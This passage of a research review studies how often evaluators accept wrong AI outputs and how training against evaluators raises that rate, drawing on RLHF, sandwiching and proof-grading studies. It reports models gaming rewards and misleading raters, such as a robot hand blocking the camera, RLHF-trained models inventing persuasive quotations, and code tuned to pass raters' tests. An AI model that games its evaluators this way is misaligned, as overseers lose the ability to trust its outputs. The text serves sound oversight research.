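# Predicting how often superhuman AI would fool its evaluators from error rates measured today

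## What a fooling rate measures and why anyone would project it

Developers of large language models rely on evaluators, either people (raters) or other AI models (judges), to decide whether a model's outputs are right. Both kinds of evaluator reject some right outputs and accept some wrong ones. The fooling rate, which statisticians call the false positive rate, is the share of wrong outputs that an evaluator accepts as right. The term does not imply intent to deceive, so it also covers a plausible arithmetic mistake that a rater accepts.

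Researchers can measure a fooling rate wherever they know the right answers, but this method doesn't work for an AI system that outperforms every available evaluator, because nobody can then say which outputs were wrong. The rate would matter most for such systems, which is why researchers might want to project it from the rates measured today.

### Training on evaluators' verdicts

An evaluator's mistakes matter more because developers use its verdicts to train models as well as to grade finished ones. The best-known method of training on verdicts is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the version that *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) set out, a human overseer compared pairs of short stretches of an agent's behaviour, and the agent learned to produce the kind the human preferred.

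Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps for training language models. Developers start with a model that can follow instructions. People then compare its answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. Finally, the language model, called the policy, writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make answers scoring above a baseline more likely and the others less likely.

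Nothing in this loop checks an answer against the truth. Lambert notes that the answer a rater chooses is often not correct, only better than the alternatives shown. A wrong output that the evaluator accepts therefore earns the same reward as a right one, and training makes similar outputs more frequent. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, a post about the early experiments, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. The robot instead learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a successful grasp from that angle and fooled the evaluators. The researchers addressed that case by adding visual cues to the scene. Raising the reward without doing the intended task better is called reward hacking.

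RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. For mathematics and code, developers often replace the human verdict with an automatic check, which compares a final answer with a key or runs a program against tests. This narrows the problem but doesn't remove it, because training amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including false positives, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of errors in such checks. Many tasks, such as creative writing, open-ended questions and long sequences of actions, have no key, so developers use learned reward models and AI judges instead. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that the scores from these models and judges are still proxies for the intended goal.

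### Three rates that are easy to confuse

To measure a fooling rate, researchers need gold labels (right answers, or trusted checks of them) that they hide from the evaluator. They collect the evaluator's verdicts, pick out the outputs that the gold labels mark as wrong, and calculate the share of those that the evaluator accepted. For example, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports this figure for human raters separately from their overall error rate.

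Three quantities describe the whole situation. Let *a* be the policy's accuracy, the fraction of its outputs that are right. Let *f* be the fooling rate, and let *t* be the fraction of right outputs that the evaluator accepts. The evaluator then accepts a fraction *a·t* + (1−*a*)*f* of everything it sees, a formula that Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, use to show how an imperfect judge distorts a model's measured score. Two further rates follow from the same three numbers:

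- The overall error rate counts both kinds of mistake: (1−*a*)*f* + *a*(1−*t*).
- The wrong share of accepted outputs is the fraction of what the evaluator lets through that is in fact wrong: (1−*a*)*f* / [(1−*a*)*f* + *a·t*].

One judge can have a lower overall error rate than another but a higher fooling rate. Collot and colleagues give an example from safety testing, in which two judges screened 1,000 model responses, about 8% of which broke safety rules. The first judge got 85% of its verdicts right and the second got 90%, but the second missed 43% of the violations while the first missed 24%. If a violation counts as a wrong output, the second judge's fooling rate was nearly twice the first's. The second judge still made fewer errors overall because violations were rare and it raised fewer false alarms.

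The wrong share behaves differently again, because it depends on how often the policy is wrong in the first place. In each of the following three situations, the evaluator accepts 90% of right outputs (*t* = 0.9).

| Situation | Accuracy *a* | Fooling rate *f* | Overall error rate | Outputs accepted | Wrong share of accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker policy | 0.6 | 0.3 | 18% | 66% | 18% |
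| Stronger policy, same tasks | 0.9 | 0.6 | 15% | 87% | 7% |
| Stronger policy, harder tasks | 0.6 | 0.6 | 30% | 78% | 31% |

The fooling rate doubles from the first row to the second, which means the evaluator has become much worse at catching any given error. Yet both other rates improve, and someone who uses the accepted outputs is better off, because the policy now makes a quarter as many errors. In the third row, people have given the stronger policy harder work, as they tend to do with stronger tools, and its accuracy is back at 60%. The fooling rate is the same as in the second row, but the wrong share has more than quadrupled.

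The arithmetic is easier to follow as odds. Among accepted outputs, the ratio of wrong to right is (1−*a*)/*a* multiplied by *f*/*t*. The first factor depends on the policy and its tasks, and the second measures how well the evaluator filters. In the three rows, the ratio is 2:9, 2:27 and 4:9. If *f* equals *t*, the second factor is one, and the evaluator's approval gives no information about whether an output is right.

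That could happen from either side, because *t* need not stay at 0.9 when the policy becomes more capable than its evaluator. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) observes that labellers who cannot follow an answer may mark it down even though it is correct, and may also rate a wrong answer highly because it looks convincing. If *t* in the second row fell to 0.6, the wrong share would be 10%, the same as the fraction of the policy's outputs that were wrong before evaluation. A projection of the fooling rate alone would not capture the effect of a falling *t*.

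Anyone making a projection therefore has to specify which quantity and which tasks it covers. The wrong share matters to someone who acts on many accepted outputs and can tolerate some errors. The fooling rate is more useful for a rare error with grave consequences, such as a mistaken assurance that a system is safe to release, because it gives the chance that evaluators accept the error if it occurs. "Evaluators will be fooled more often" could refer to either quantity, and the table shows that the two can move in opposite directions.

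A developer can also use *f* to estimate the policy's accuracy without gold labels. Without them, the developer sees only how often the evaluator accepts, but knowing *t* and *f* makes it possible to solve the acceptance formula for accuracy: *a* = (acceptance rate − *f*) / (*t* − *f*). Epidemiologists have long used the same correction for imperfect medical tests. The result depends on having the right *f*. In the third row, the evaluator accepts 78% of outputs. A developer who used the fooling rate of 0.3 from the first row would infer an accuracy of 80% and a wrong share of about 8%. The true figures are 60% and 31%.

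### What a measured rate belongs to

The raters' fooling rate depends on the kind of wrong outputs they see as well as on the raters themselves. Collot and colleagues are right that *f* and *t*, unlike the other rates, do not change merely because the mix of right and wrong outputs changes. But this holds only while the wrong outputs are of the same kind, and a new policy may produce new kinds.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested how far a judge's error rates carry over from one model to another, using *J*, or *t* − *f*, which is one for a perfect judge and zero for a judge whose verdicts are worthless. Two small language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. On biology questions the judge, Mistral Large, had a *J* of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, and it was especially poor at rejecting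 Gemma's wrong answers. Gemma was actually about 5 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but correcting both models' scores with the same pair of error rates made it appear 33 points less accurate. On mathematics questions the judge's *J* was 0.52 for Qwen and 0.40 for Gemma, a difference within the margin of error. The judge's error rates therefore carried over tolerably in one subject and badly in another, even between two ordinary models of similar size whose answers humans can check. This case study of two models does not tell us how large the shift would be elsewhere, but it does show that a fooling rate belongs to a particular combination of evaluator, policy and tasks.

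The set of wrong outputs changes as a policy becomes more accurate. The policy gets the easy questions right, so its remaining errors are on harder ones, where evaluators are probably weaker too. Its fooling rate can therefore rise even if no single error has become more convincing. Wen and colleagues guard against this when they compare a model before and after training by computing the rate only on questions that both versions got wrong. Comparisons across studies without such a restriction may involve different questions.

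The fooling rate also depends on how the gold label is defined. If the task is to reason validly, a correct answer that the policy reached through flawed steps counts as a wrong output, as Gupta and Joshi note. If only the answer counts, the same output is correct, so an evaluator's verdict on it can be right under one definition and wrong under the other. Gold labels also contain mistakes. In one study that Gupta and Joshi survey, a stricter set of tests suggested that a programming benchmark's original tests had a false positive rate of about 15%, but inspection showed that only about half of the suspect programs were wrong.

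### From checkable tasks to superhuman ones

Earlier researchers also hoped to learn about future evaluators by studying present ones. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. The paper builds on a proposal by the researcher Ajeya Cotra called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task on which a model is already more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts then judge the result. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to make a language model give sound medical advice, and clinicians check the advice afterwards. The non-experts stand in for all of humanity at some later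 date. The argument is that if they learn to supervise well enough, people can eventually use the same methods, without experts, on systems that outperform the best experts alive.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the most detailed account of why the last step is hard. It considers a plan in which AI agents do much of the research meant to show that the next generation of AI is safe, while people review it. In most fields, an error that reviewers miss comes to light later, when someone builds on the result and it fails. Here that failure might be the release of a dangerous system, so the people in charge would need to know beforehand how often their reviewers miss errors. But researchers can test their methods reliably only on systems weaker than humans, where they can still judge the outcome.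 They cannot directly measure how a method generalises to tasks on which they cannot evaluate performance. The paper recommends two kinds of stand-in, which work because somebody already knows the right answer: tasks that an expert can check and a non-expert cannot, and completed research problems whose solutions appeared after the model's training data ends.

A study measures an evaluator's fooling rate for a given policy on tasks where someone can establish which outputs are right. A projection applies that rate, perhaps with an adjustment, to a later policy on superhuman tasks, meaning tasks on which the policy does better than any available human evaluator could. The question is whether the projected rate matches the actual rate on those tasks and, if not, whether it is too low or too high. "Superhuman" describes a task here, not a whole system, because the same policy may be far beyond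 its evaluators in one subject while they can still judge its work in another. The answer can therefore vary by subject for a single model.

The later setting will differ from today's in several ways. Developers will have trained or selected the later policy to win evaluators' approval, perhaps much more intensively than today's. This is optimisation pressure. A rate measured on a fixed batch of outputs doesn't show what further training against that evaluator would do, and researchers obtained nearly all the checker error rates that Gupta and Joshi collected in this way. The capability gap, the distance by which the policy's ability on a task exceeds the evaluator's, will also be wider, and Bowkis and colleagues expect it to bring mistakes unlike those that humans make and arguments that no human can follow. Persuasiveness may grow too, though not necessarily in step with ability, since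 a model can get better at arguing for an answer without getting better at finding the right one. Evaluators will also change. When tasks approach or exceed expert difficulty, they may need other AI models to help them find errors, as Yang and colleagues suggest. This help could lower the fooling rate, or raise it if the helper is wrong in the same places as the policy. Finally, there will be no more gold labels, so researchers will lose the usual way to check whether the projection was accurate.

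## How often people accept wrong answers on coding, maths and factual tasks

The best-known starting rate for a projection comes from an experiment by Wen and colleagues on how RLHF affects human raters. Under time limits, the raters checked models' answers about long passages and short computer programs, before and after the models had trained on a stand-in for human approval.

### Raters with three to ten minutes

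For the reading task, the researchers used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They reduced each question to two choices, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model picked a choice and wrote an argument for it. A rater then had three minutes to decide which choice was right, with the passage and the model's argument on screen. The 35 raters were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, hired through the freelancing site Upwork. The answers treated as correct came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit.

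For the programming task, the model wrote Python programs for problems from APPS, a collection of algorithmic puzzles. A program counted as right only if it passed all of the problem's tests, and problems had 34 tests on average. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. Each task used 250 questions. Raters did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training, and nobody judged the same question twice.

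The models were Llama 2 7B for reading and DeepSeek-Coder 7B for code. Both are several generations old and have about seven billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. The researchers trained the reading model against two reward models. One imitated the verdicts of people who had judged the same kind of question without a time limit. The other learned from Chatbot Arena, where users compare the answers of two models. There were too few human verdicts on code to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded the code model when its program passed the two easiest tests. Raters checked programs in a similar way, writing an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot. The two-test rule's verdicts correlated with the raters' at 0.59, almost as closely as raters' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

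| Task and training reward | Change in raters' approval | Overall error rate, before and after | Fooling rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Code, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

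The models' accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases, while the fooling rate rose by 18 to 24 percentage points. In the first row, the raters ended up wrong more than half the time.

The first two rows start from the same model, but its fooling rate is 41.0% in one and 46.7% in the other. This is partly because each comparison counts only questions that both versions got wrong, and that set depends on the trained version. The sampling plan leaves roughly 100 such questions per comparison, so differences of a few points mean little, but a rise of 24 points is much too large to be explained by chance variation in a sample this small.

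Raters' comments suggest how training changed the wrong outputs. The reading model made up evidence both before and after training, but before training that evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, the model defended a wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up quotations full of statistics, and the statistics persuaded the rater. Before training, it also sometimes began by defending one choice and finished by defending the other, which revealed the error to raters. Training made its arguments more consistent. The coding model's wrong programs typically failed a rater's first test before training, but afterwards they could pass all three to five tests that the rater wrote. They also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters gave up reading them and relied on tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full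 test set and the earlier model's passed 58.3%, but only the trained model's program passed the rater's own tests.

To test whether the flawed rewards were responsible, Wen and colleagues also trained models on the gold labels, rewarding only correct answers and programs that passed every test. Raters judged these models on 160 of the 250 questions. Accuracy rose, and the fooling rate increased much less than it had with the flawed rewards. On the reading task, training had not rewarded the model for arguing well, so its arguments were generally unconvincing and raters often marked themselves unsure. Training therefore doesn't have to make a model's errors much more convincing if the reward depends on correctness, but such a reward needs gold labels, which superhuman tasks lack.

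The raters put at least as much effort into judging the trained models. On reading, they used the full three minutes for both versions. On code, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety. Error rates rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of individual raters in the three set-ups, so a few gullible people did not drive the result. The statistical evidence is weaker for code (*p* = 0.049) than for reading (*p* = 0.003), as one would expect with only ten raters.

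Parts of the study's design probably kept the rates down. The researchers initially hired 45 people for reading and 20 for code, then dropped those who did badly in a training round, including people who agreed blindly with the model. They paid more for correct verdicts. Raters gave their confidence on a five-point scale, and an output counted as accepted only if the rater was more than 50% confident in it, so raters who were unsure did not count as fooled. A company that used unscreened raters and required a yes or no might see higher rates from the same outputs.

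The study covered only two kinds of task, asked raters only for verdicts of right or wrong, and did not vary the raters' ability, as its authors note. It also set only one time limit per task. The results give fooling rates at several points, but they can't be used to estimate how the rate changes with the capability gap. That would require at least two sizes of gap with everything else held fixed, and the experiment has one per task. The figures before and after training do not supply a second, because training hardly changed the models' ability. Comparing reading with code does not help either, since the raters, models, time limits and rewards all differ.

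It isn't clear that the model was more capable than the raters. When people had time to read the passage, they answered the reading questions reliably enough to set the gold labels. The raters were at a disadvantage mainly because their time was limited, and they still accepted about two thirds of a small model's wrong answers.

### Sandwiching and what raters already know

Another way to create a gap is to recruit people who lack knowledge that the model has, as in sandwiching. The first experiment of this kind, by Bowman and colleagues, simplified the design by letting participants talk to the model but not retrain it, and by using existing answer keys instead of experts. The tasks were MMLU, a set of exam questions on specialised subjects, and QuALITY, with a five-minute limit for passages that ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read. For each task, five people answered the same 100 questions.

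The participants knew the assistant was unreliable and could question it however they liked. With its help, they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than without it. Bowman and colleagues saw this as an encouraging sign that people can get reliable work from a model they cannot fully check.

These results leave out one participant on each task. On MMLU, one person scored 84% without any help, against 57% for the other four. On timed QuALITY, one person scored 89%, against 49% for the rest. Both also beat the model's best result, so they had to be excluded because sandwiching requires evaluators who are less capable than the model. But the gap on QuALITY, where everyone had the same five minutes for the same passages, is larger than the effect of RLHF in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. A fooling rate measured with a handful of raters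 could depend heavily on which people are chosen.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, examined the transcripts to find the source of the improvement. On MMLU, people who ended with the right answer had taken fewer turns with the model than people who ended with the wrong one, averaging 4.5 against 5.6. In a replication, the difference was larger, 3.6 against 5.8. If long questioning was exposing the model's mistakes, one would expect the people who ended with the right answer to have taken more turns. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants instead answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise trusted the model.

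A made-up example shows why this strategy works and why it might stop working. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right. A rater knows the answers to 40, including 10 of the 30 that the model gets wrong. By using their own knowledge on those 40 and deferring to the model on the other 60, the rater gets 80 right, which is better than the model and far better than the rater could do alone. The rater accepts 20 of the model's 30 wrong answers, so the fooling rate is 67%. Now suppose a later model also learns the 10 answers that only the rater knew. The rater still gets 80 right but accepts all 20 of the model's remaining errors, so the fooling rate is 100%. The rater never caught a mistake by examining either model's reasoning. Projecting the first model's fooling rate onto the second would therefore have given a large underestimate.

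The evidence that participants did this is indirect. Hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more wrong answers, which would produce the same pattern whatever strategy people used. The pattern is also missing from the reading task, where right and wrong answers both took about 4.5 turns in the original data. Participants could not have known the reading answers beforehand, yet they still outscored the model. The reanalysis therefore plausibly explains part of the gain on factual questions, but not the gain on reading.

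A sandwiching experiment has to control for what its non-experts know that the model doesn't. Even non-experts who know less than the model on average may have some of this knowledge, and the model will fool them less often as a result. If more capable models have fewer such gaps in their knowledge, this advantage will shrink. A better stand-in for an outmatched evaluator would be someone who knows almost nothing about any of the questions and has to judge the answers on other grounds.

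### Raters who expect the model to be right

Recchia and colleagues tried to create that situation in two experiments. They used two-option questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine or surgery, and Lojban, a constructed language that hardly anyone speaks. They chose the questions so that the model was right on 75% of them, and told participants that it was right most of the time but not always. People who check the work of a capable AI system are likely to believe something similar.

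In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions, one of which GPT-3.5 had got wrong. They first answered on their own, then questioned the model for as long as they wanted. The median total time per question was about seven minutes. They also received tips from the earlier sandwiching experiment, such as resetting the conversation and asking again to see whether the model contradicted itself. On their own they were right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. After talking to the model they were right 71% of the time, significantly worse than the 75% they would have scored by always accepting its original answer.

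The paper gives the fooling rate only in a chart, but it can be calculated from two numbers in the text. The model's original answer was wrong in 192 cases, one for each participant, and in 72 of them the participant ended up with the right answer. The other 62% or so were fooled, counting those who were undecided. The overall accuracy of 71% then implies that participants ended up with the right answer in about 82% of the cases where the model was right. In the notation used earlier, *f* is about 0.62 and *t* about 0.82. If a model is wrong 25% of the time, filtering at these rates still leaves about 20% of accepted outputs wrong.

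Even the 72 successes overstate how good the participants were at spotting errors. When Recchia and colleagues read the conversations, they found that in 20 of them the model had switched to arguing for the correct answer. In another 12, the participant had apparently clicked the wrong option by mistake, already known the answer, broken the rules by looking it up, or learned nothing useful. In the remaining 40, about one in five of the model's wrong answers, participants had drawn out contradictions, pieced together the right answer from the model's replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues add that a model whose false claims were consistent with each other would give raters fewer contradictions to find.

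Half of the participants saw two arguments written by the model, one for each answer, before they began asking questions. The researchers hoped this would counteract confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. The arguments made people less inclined to follow the model. Someone who started out undecided would have ended up about 74% confident in the model's answer after seeing both arguments, compared with about 83% without them. Participants who saw both arguments were also more often right when the model was wrong, but this result came from an exploratory analysis, so it is suggestive rather than established. The planned comparison found no significant benefit in overall accuracy (73% against 69%), and the probability estimates of those who saw the arguments were less well calibrated. Later work on debate tests the idea more thoroughly.

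The second experiment gave people much better conditions. Its 106 freelancers had already done similar work properly for the researchers, and each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes checking it online, without using other AI tools. They earned $17.50 per question, and those who joined in the second wave could earn another $15 for each correct answer. Half also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up.

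Overall accuracy was 74% without the list and 73% with it, so 20 minutes of research per question left people about as accurate as if they had accepted every answer. An accuracy of 74% is compatible with a very high fooling rate. If the group without the list accepted 90% of the right answers, it must have accepted about 74% of the wrong ones, and if it accepted 95% of the right answers, about 89% of the wrong ones. Participants leaned less towards the model's answer when it was wrong than when it was right, but their confidence in its wrong answers rose on average during the research. They seem to have taken support for any of the model's claims as support for its conclusion, even though they were offered a bonus for correct answers.

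Ten other people answered the same questions using only web searches, without seeing GPT-4's answers. They averaged 73%, but their scores varied far more than those of the 106 people who had seen the answers. Two got almost 90% right, more than anyone in the larger group, and two did very badly. The group of ten is too small to settle whether seeing the AI's answer first made people less accurate, but the pattern fits the idea that it pulls everyone, including good researchers, towards the model's accuracy.

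This could affect projections even if raters' skill doesn't change. The more often a model is right, the more reasonable it is to trust it, and the less likely a rater is to keep looking for an error when it is wrong. The fooling rate could therefore rise with the model's reputation alone, even as the share of accepted outputs that are wrong falls.

### Difficult tasks and difficult checks

If fooling rates rose steadily with task difficulty, that would provide some of the slope that these experiments lack. The most relevant human data come from *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024). The researchers tested models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and tasks such as reformatting a list or a schedule. They estimated each question's difficulty as the percentage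 of people whom others would expect to fail it. Participants, mostly non-experts, then marked models' outputs as correct, incorrect or avoiding the question, or said they were unsure.

Participants often accepted wrong answers on both easy and hard questions. Zhou and colleagues hoped to find a safe region for each task, a range of easy questions on which models rarely made mistakes and people noticed the mistakes that occurred. They found one only for easy sums and a wider range of anagrams. As questions became harder, the models made more errors, but people did not reject more outputs, even though they could tell the questions were hard.

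This last finding is some evidence about the fooling rate, even without exact percentages. Raters who accepted a fixed fraction of right outputs and a smaller fixed fraction of wrong ones would reject more outputs as wrong ones became more common. Rejections did not increase, so either the raters could not tell right outputs from wrong ones to begin with, or they became more accepting of right outputs, wrong outputs or both as difficulty grew. The authors interpret the finding as over-reliance on the models.

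Some tasks, such as anagrams, are hard to do but easy to check. Few people can unscramble a sixteen-letter word, but anyone can compare the letters of a proposed solution with the original. A model could therefore be far better than people at anagrams and still hardly ever fool them. A projection based on how hard a task is to do would get such cases wrong, so the fooling rate probably depends on the gap between the model's ability to produce an answer and the rater's ability to check it.

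The study covered models from 2020 to 2023 and excluded systems that use tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques, but one of its trends may still be relevant. The earlier models often gave no real answer, which was easy to see, while later versions trained to follow instructions gave plausible wrong answers instead. A model that stops declining hard questions makes more errors that raters can catch only by checking.

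*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) describes how checking can get worse as the material gets denser. Over three rounds of judging chatbots' answers, evaluators relied more and more on surface cues, such as fluent prose and plausible citations, and let well-formed errors pass. They also tended to blur separate criteria, such as correctness and relevance. The researchers changed both the tasks and the scoring forms between rounds, so density may not be the only cause.

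### Expert raters and mathematical proofs

All of the raters discussed so far were short of time or working outside their expertise. In mathematics, researchers have recruited qualified raters who were not rushed, but there seems to be little human data on AI-written proofs, and most of it comes from attempts to build datasets rather than from studies of the raters.

The largest source is *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025). Thirteen people who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, or reached the last stage of selection for it, graded 5,062 proofs by six AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The problems came from well-known competitions, and about 43% of the proofs were correct. The graders could compare proofs with official solutions where these existed, and could decline to grade a proof they found too convoluted.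 For most of the project, they also saw an AI-written summary that flagged possible problems.

Two raters graded about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of those. Raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if each errs independently with probability *p*, then (1−*p*)² + *p*² = 0.904. This gives an overall error rate of about 5% per rater, and it assumes that raters are equally likely to pass a bad proof and to fail a good one. But Dekoninck and colleagues report that most disagreements arose because one rater had overlooked an error. If every disagreement happened this way, the same figures would imply a fooling rate of 8% or 9%.

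Both figures are far below those for timed non-experts, but they could be too low. The calculation assumes that the two raters make mistakes independently. An error subtle enough to escape one former olympiad contestant is more likely than average to escape another, and when both miss it, their agreement doesn't reveal the mistake. For superhuman proofs, these shared mistakes could be the most important ones, because every available rater might have the same blind spot. The gold labels here are the raters' own verdicts, whereas those in the reading and programming experiments came from people with more time or from a larger set of tests.

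Models also give raters little warning that an answer is wrong. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), which tested models on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad problems, notes that human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem, but the models almost always claimed to have solved it. The only exceptions were two attempts in which one model conceded that it could not produce a rigorous solution. Common faults in the other attempts were unjustified steps and treating a critical part of the proof as trivial. A rater who skims is likely to miss these faults because the proof reads smoothly where the argument is missing.

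Detailed marking schemes seem to help raters agree. In *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), two people using the same scheme gave identical marks to 82% of 50 exam answers and never differed by two points or more. But high-school students wrote these answers, and AI judges in the same study made far more errors on students' work than on AI-written solutions to the same problems. If human raters are also affected by whether a student or a model made the mistake, rates from grading students will not apply to grading models.

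### Time limits and the size of each figure

None of these studies gave similar raters different amounts of time for the same outputs, so they cannot show how much each extra minute lowers the fooling rate. They do suggest that how much extra time helps depends on why the rater is at a disadvantage. On QuALITY, raters are at a disadvantage because they have not read the passage. More time lets them read it, and the untimed readers who set the gold labels show that people can then answer well. On the law, surgery and Lojban questions, raters lacked expertise, and 20 minutes of searching did little to make up for that. Participants in the second wave could take longer than 20 minutes, but few did.

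Superhuman tasks are also hard to evaluate because raters lack expertise, so an extra hour might help them check individual steps but would not make up for what they don't know. The high error rates for reading and code under time pressure could therefore overstate how often evaluators who take their time would be fooled on today's tasks, yet still understate how often they would be fooled on superhuman ones. The low rate for proofs comes from raters who could have solved many of the problems themselves, which they could not do on superhuman tasks.

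The table puts the figures side by side. They differ in too many respects at once for anyone to draw a line through them.

| Study and task | Raters | Time allowed | Model | Rate | What makes it high or low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, reading | 35 screened freelancers | 3 minutes | Llama 2 7B | Fooling rate 41–47% before RLHF, 65–70% after | Higher: too little time to read the passage, training on approval. Lower: screening, "unsure" not counted as acceptance |
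| Wen and colleagues, code | 10 students who knew Python | 10 minutes | DeepSeek-Coder 7B | Fooling rate 30% before RLHF, 48% after | Higher: few and simple tests, training on similar tests. Lower: raters could run the code |
| Recchia and colleagues, law, medicine and Lojban | 192 online participants | No fixed limit, median about 7 minutes | GPT-3.5 | Fooling rate about 62% | Higher: no expertise, belief that the model is usually right. Lower: model sometimes contradicted itself |
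| Recchia and colleagues, law, surgery and Lojban | 106 selected freelancers | About 20 minutes, with web search | GPT-4 | Overall error rate 26–27% | Higher: seeing the model's answer first. Lower: model right 75% of the time, which can hide a high fooling rate |
| Zhou and colleagues, five kinds of short task | Mostly non-experts | Not a variable in the study | GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models, 2020–2023 | Errors reliably caught only on easy sums and many anagrams | Higher: plausible answers that are hard to check. Lower: answers that anyone can verify |
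| Dekoninck and colleagues, competition proofs | 13 people of olympiad standard | No fixed limit | Six models of 2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Overall error rate about 5%; fooling rate up to 8–9% if all errors were oversights | Lower: expertise, official solutions, AI-written summaries, shared mistakes that agreement cannot reveal |

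## How training against an evaluator raises its fooling rate

In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the fooling rate rose by 18 to 24 percentage points when models were trained on a stand-in for raters' approval. The arithmetic of a single training step shows how such a rise happens.

### How accepted errors enter training

Many developers train language models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each answer's reward with the average reward for a group of answers to the same question. In the simplest case, an accepted answer gets a reward of 1 and a rejected one gets 0. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely, and the adjustment is larger the further the reward is from the average.

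Suppose the policy writes eight answers, three right and five wrong. The evaluator accepts all three right answers and two of the wrong ones, a fooling rate of 40%. Five of the eight answers earn a reward of 1, so the average reward is 0.625.

| Answers | Number | Push from this evaluator | Push from a perfect evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, accepted | 3 | +0.375 | +0.625 |
| Wrong, accepted here | 2 | +0.375 | −0.375 |
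| Wrong, rejected | 3 | −0.625 | −0.375 |

Each accepted wrong answer gets the same push as each right one. The accepted errors also raise the group's average, which weakens the push on the right answers. The five wrong answers still get a negative push on average (−0.225), so the policy becomes more accurate, but the evaluator accepts a growing share of the errors that remain. The fooling rate therefore rises along with accuracy, and the 40% measured at the start no longer applies to the trained policy.

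In the notation used earlier, the average push is (1−*a*)(*t*−*f*) on right answers and −*a*(*t*−*f*) on wrong ones. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that if every wrong answer has the same chance of acceptance, training raises accuracy when *t* is above *f*, lowers it when *t* is below *f*, and has no systematic effect when the two are equal. As long as *t* is above *f*, random mistakes of this kind mostly slow learning, as Gupta and Joshi found. One model in their survey scored 72% on a set of maths problems after training with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 76% after training with correct rewards.

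But evaluators' mistakes are rarely random. If a mistake depends on some feature of the output, the model can learn to produce that feature. In one experiment Gupta and Joshi describe, a checker wrongly accepted any answer containing a particular word, and training drove the model's accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a similar flaw earned a reward only half the time, the model never exploited it. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of an evaluator's errors matters more than their rate, and that an evaluator's accuracy before training is a poor predictor of how reliable it will be during training.

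### What ideal training would do to the rate

*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) starts from a known result about an idealised version of this process. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The policy that best balances reward against this penalty multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor relative to the rejected ones. In this idealised case, training shifts probability from rejected answers to accepted ones without changing the proportion of accepted answers that are wrong.

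Applied to the eight-answer example, with *w* as the factor, the filter has these effects:

| Factor *w* | Answers accepted | Accuracy | Fooling rate | Wrong share of accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (before training) | 63% | 38% | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 83% | 50% | 67% | 40% |
| 10 | 94% | 57% | 87% | 40% |
| No limit | 100% | 60% | 100% | 40% |

The odds that the evaluator accepts a wrong answer, *f*/(1−*f*), grow by the factor *w*. With enough training, any fooling rate above zero therefore approaches 100%, even if the policy never invents a new kind of error, because it stops making the errors that the evaluator would have caught. The share of accepted answers that are wrong stays the same, so using an accepted answer to this question is as risky as before, but the evaluator can no longer be relied on to catch an error when one occurs. Across many questions, the overall share can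 still change, because training raises acceptance more on some questions than on others.

### When accepted errors spread and when they fade

Actual training differs from the filter because a model uses the same parameters for every question, so making an answer more likely on one question also affects its answers to others. Li and colleagues studied this by training a tiny network of about 100,000 parameters on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. For each problem, the checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. The researchers varied only how many problems shared the same wrong answer, so the checker's error rate, measured without regard to the policy, stayed fixed.

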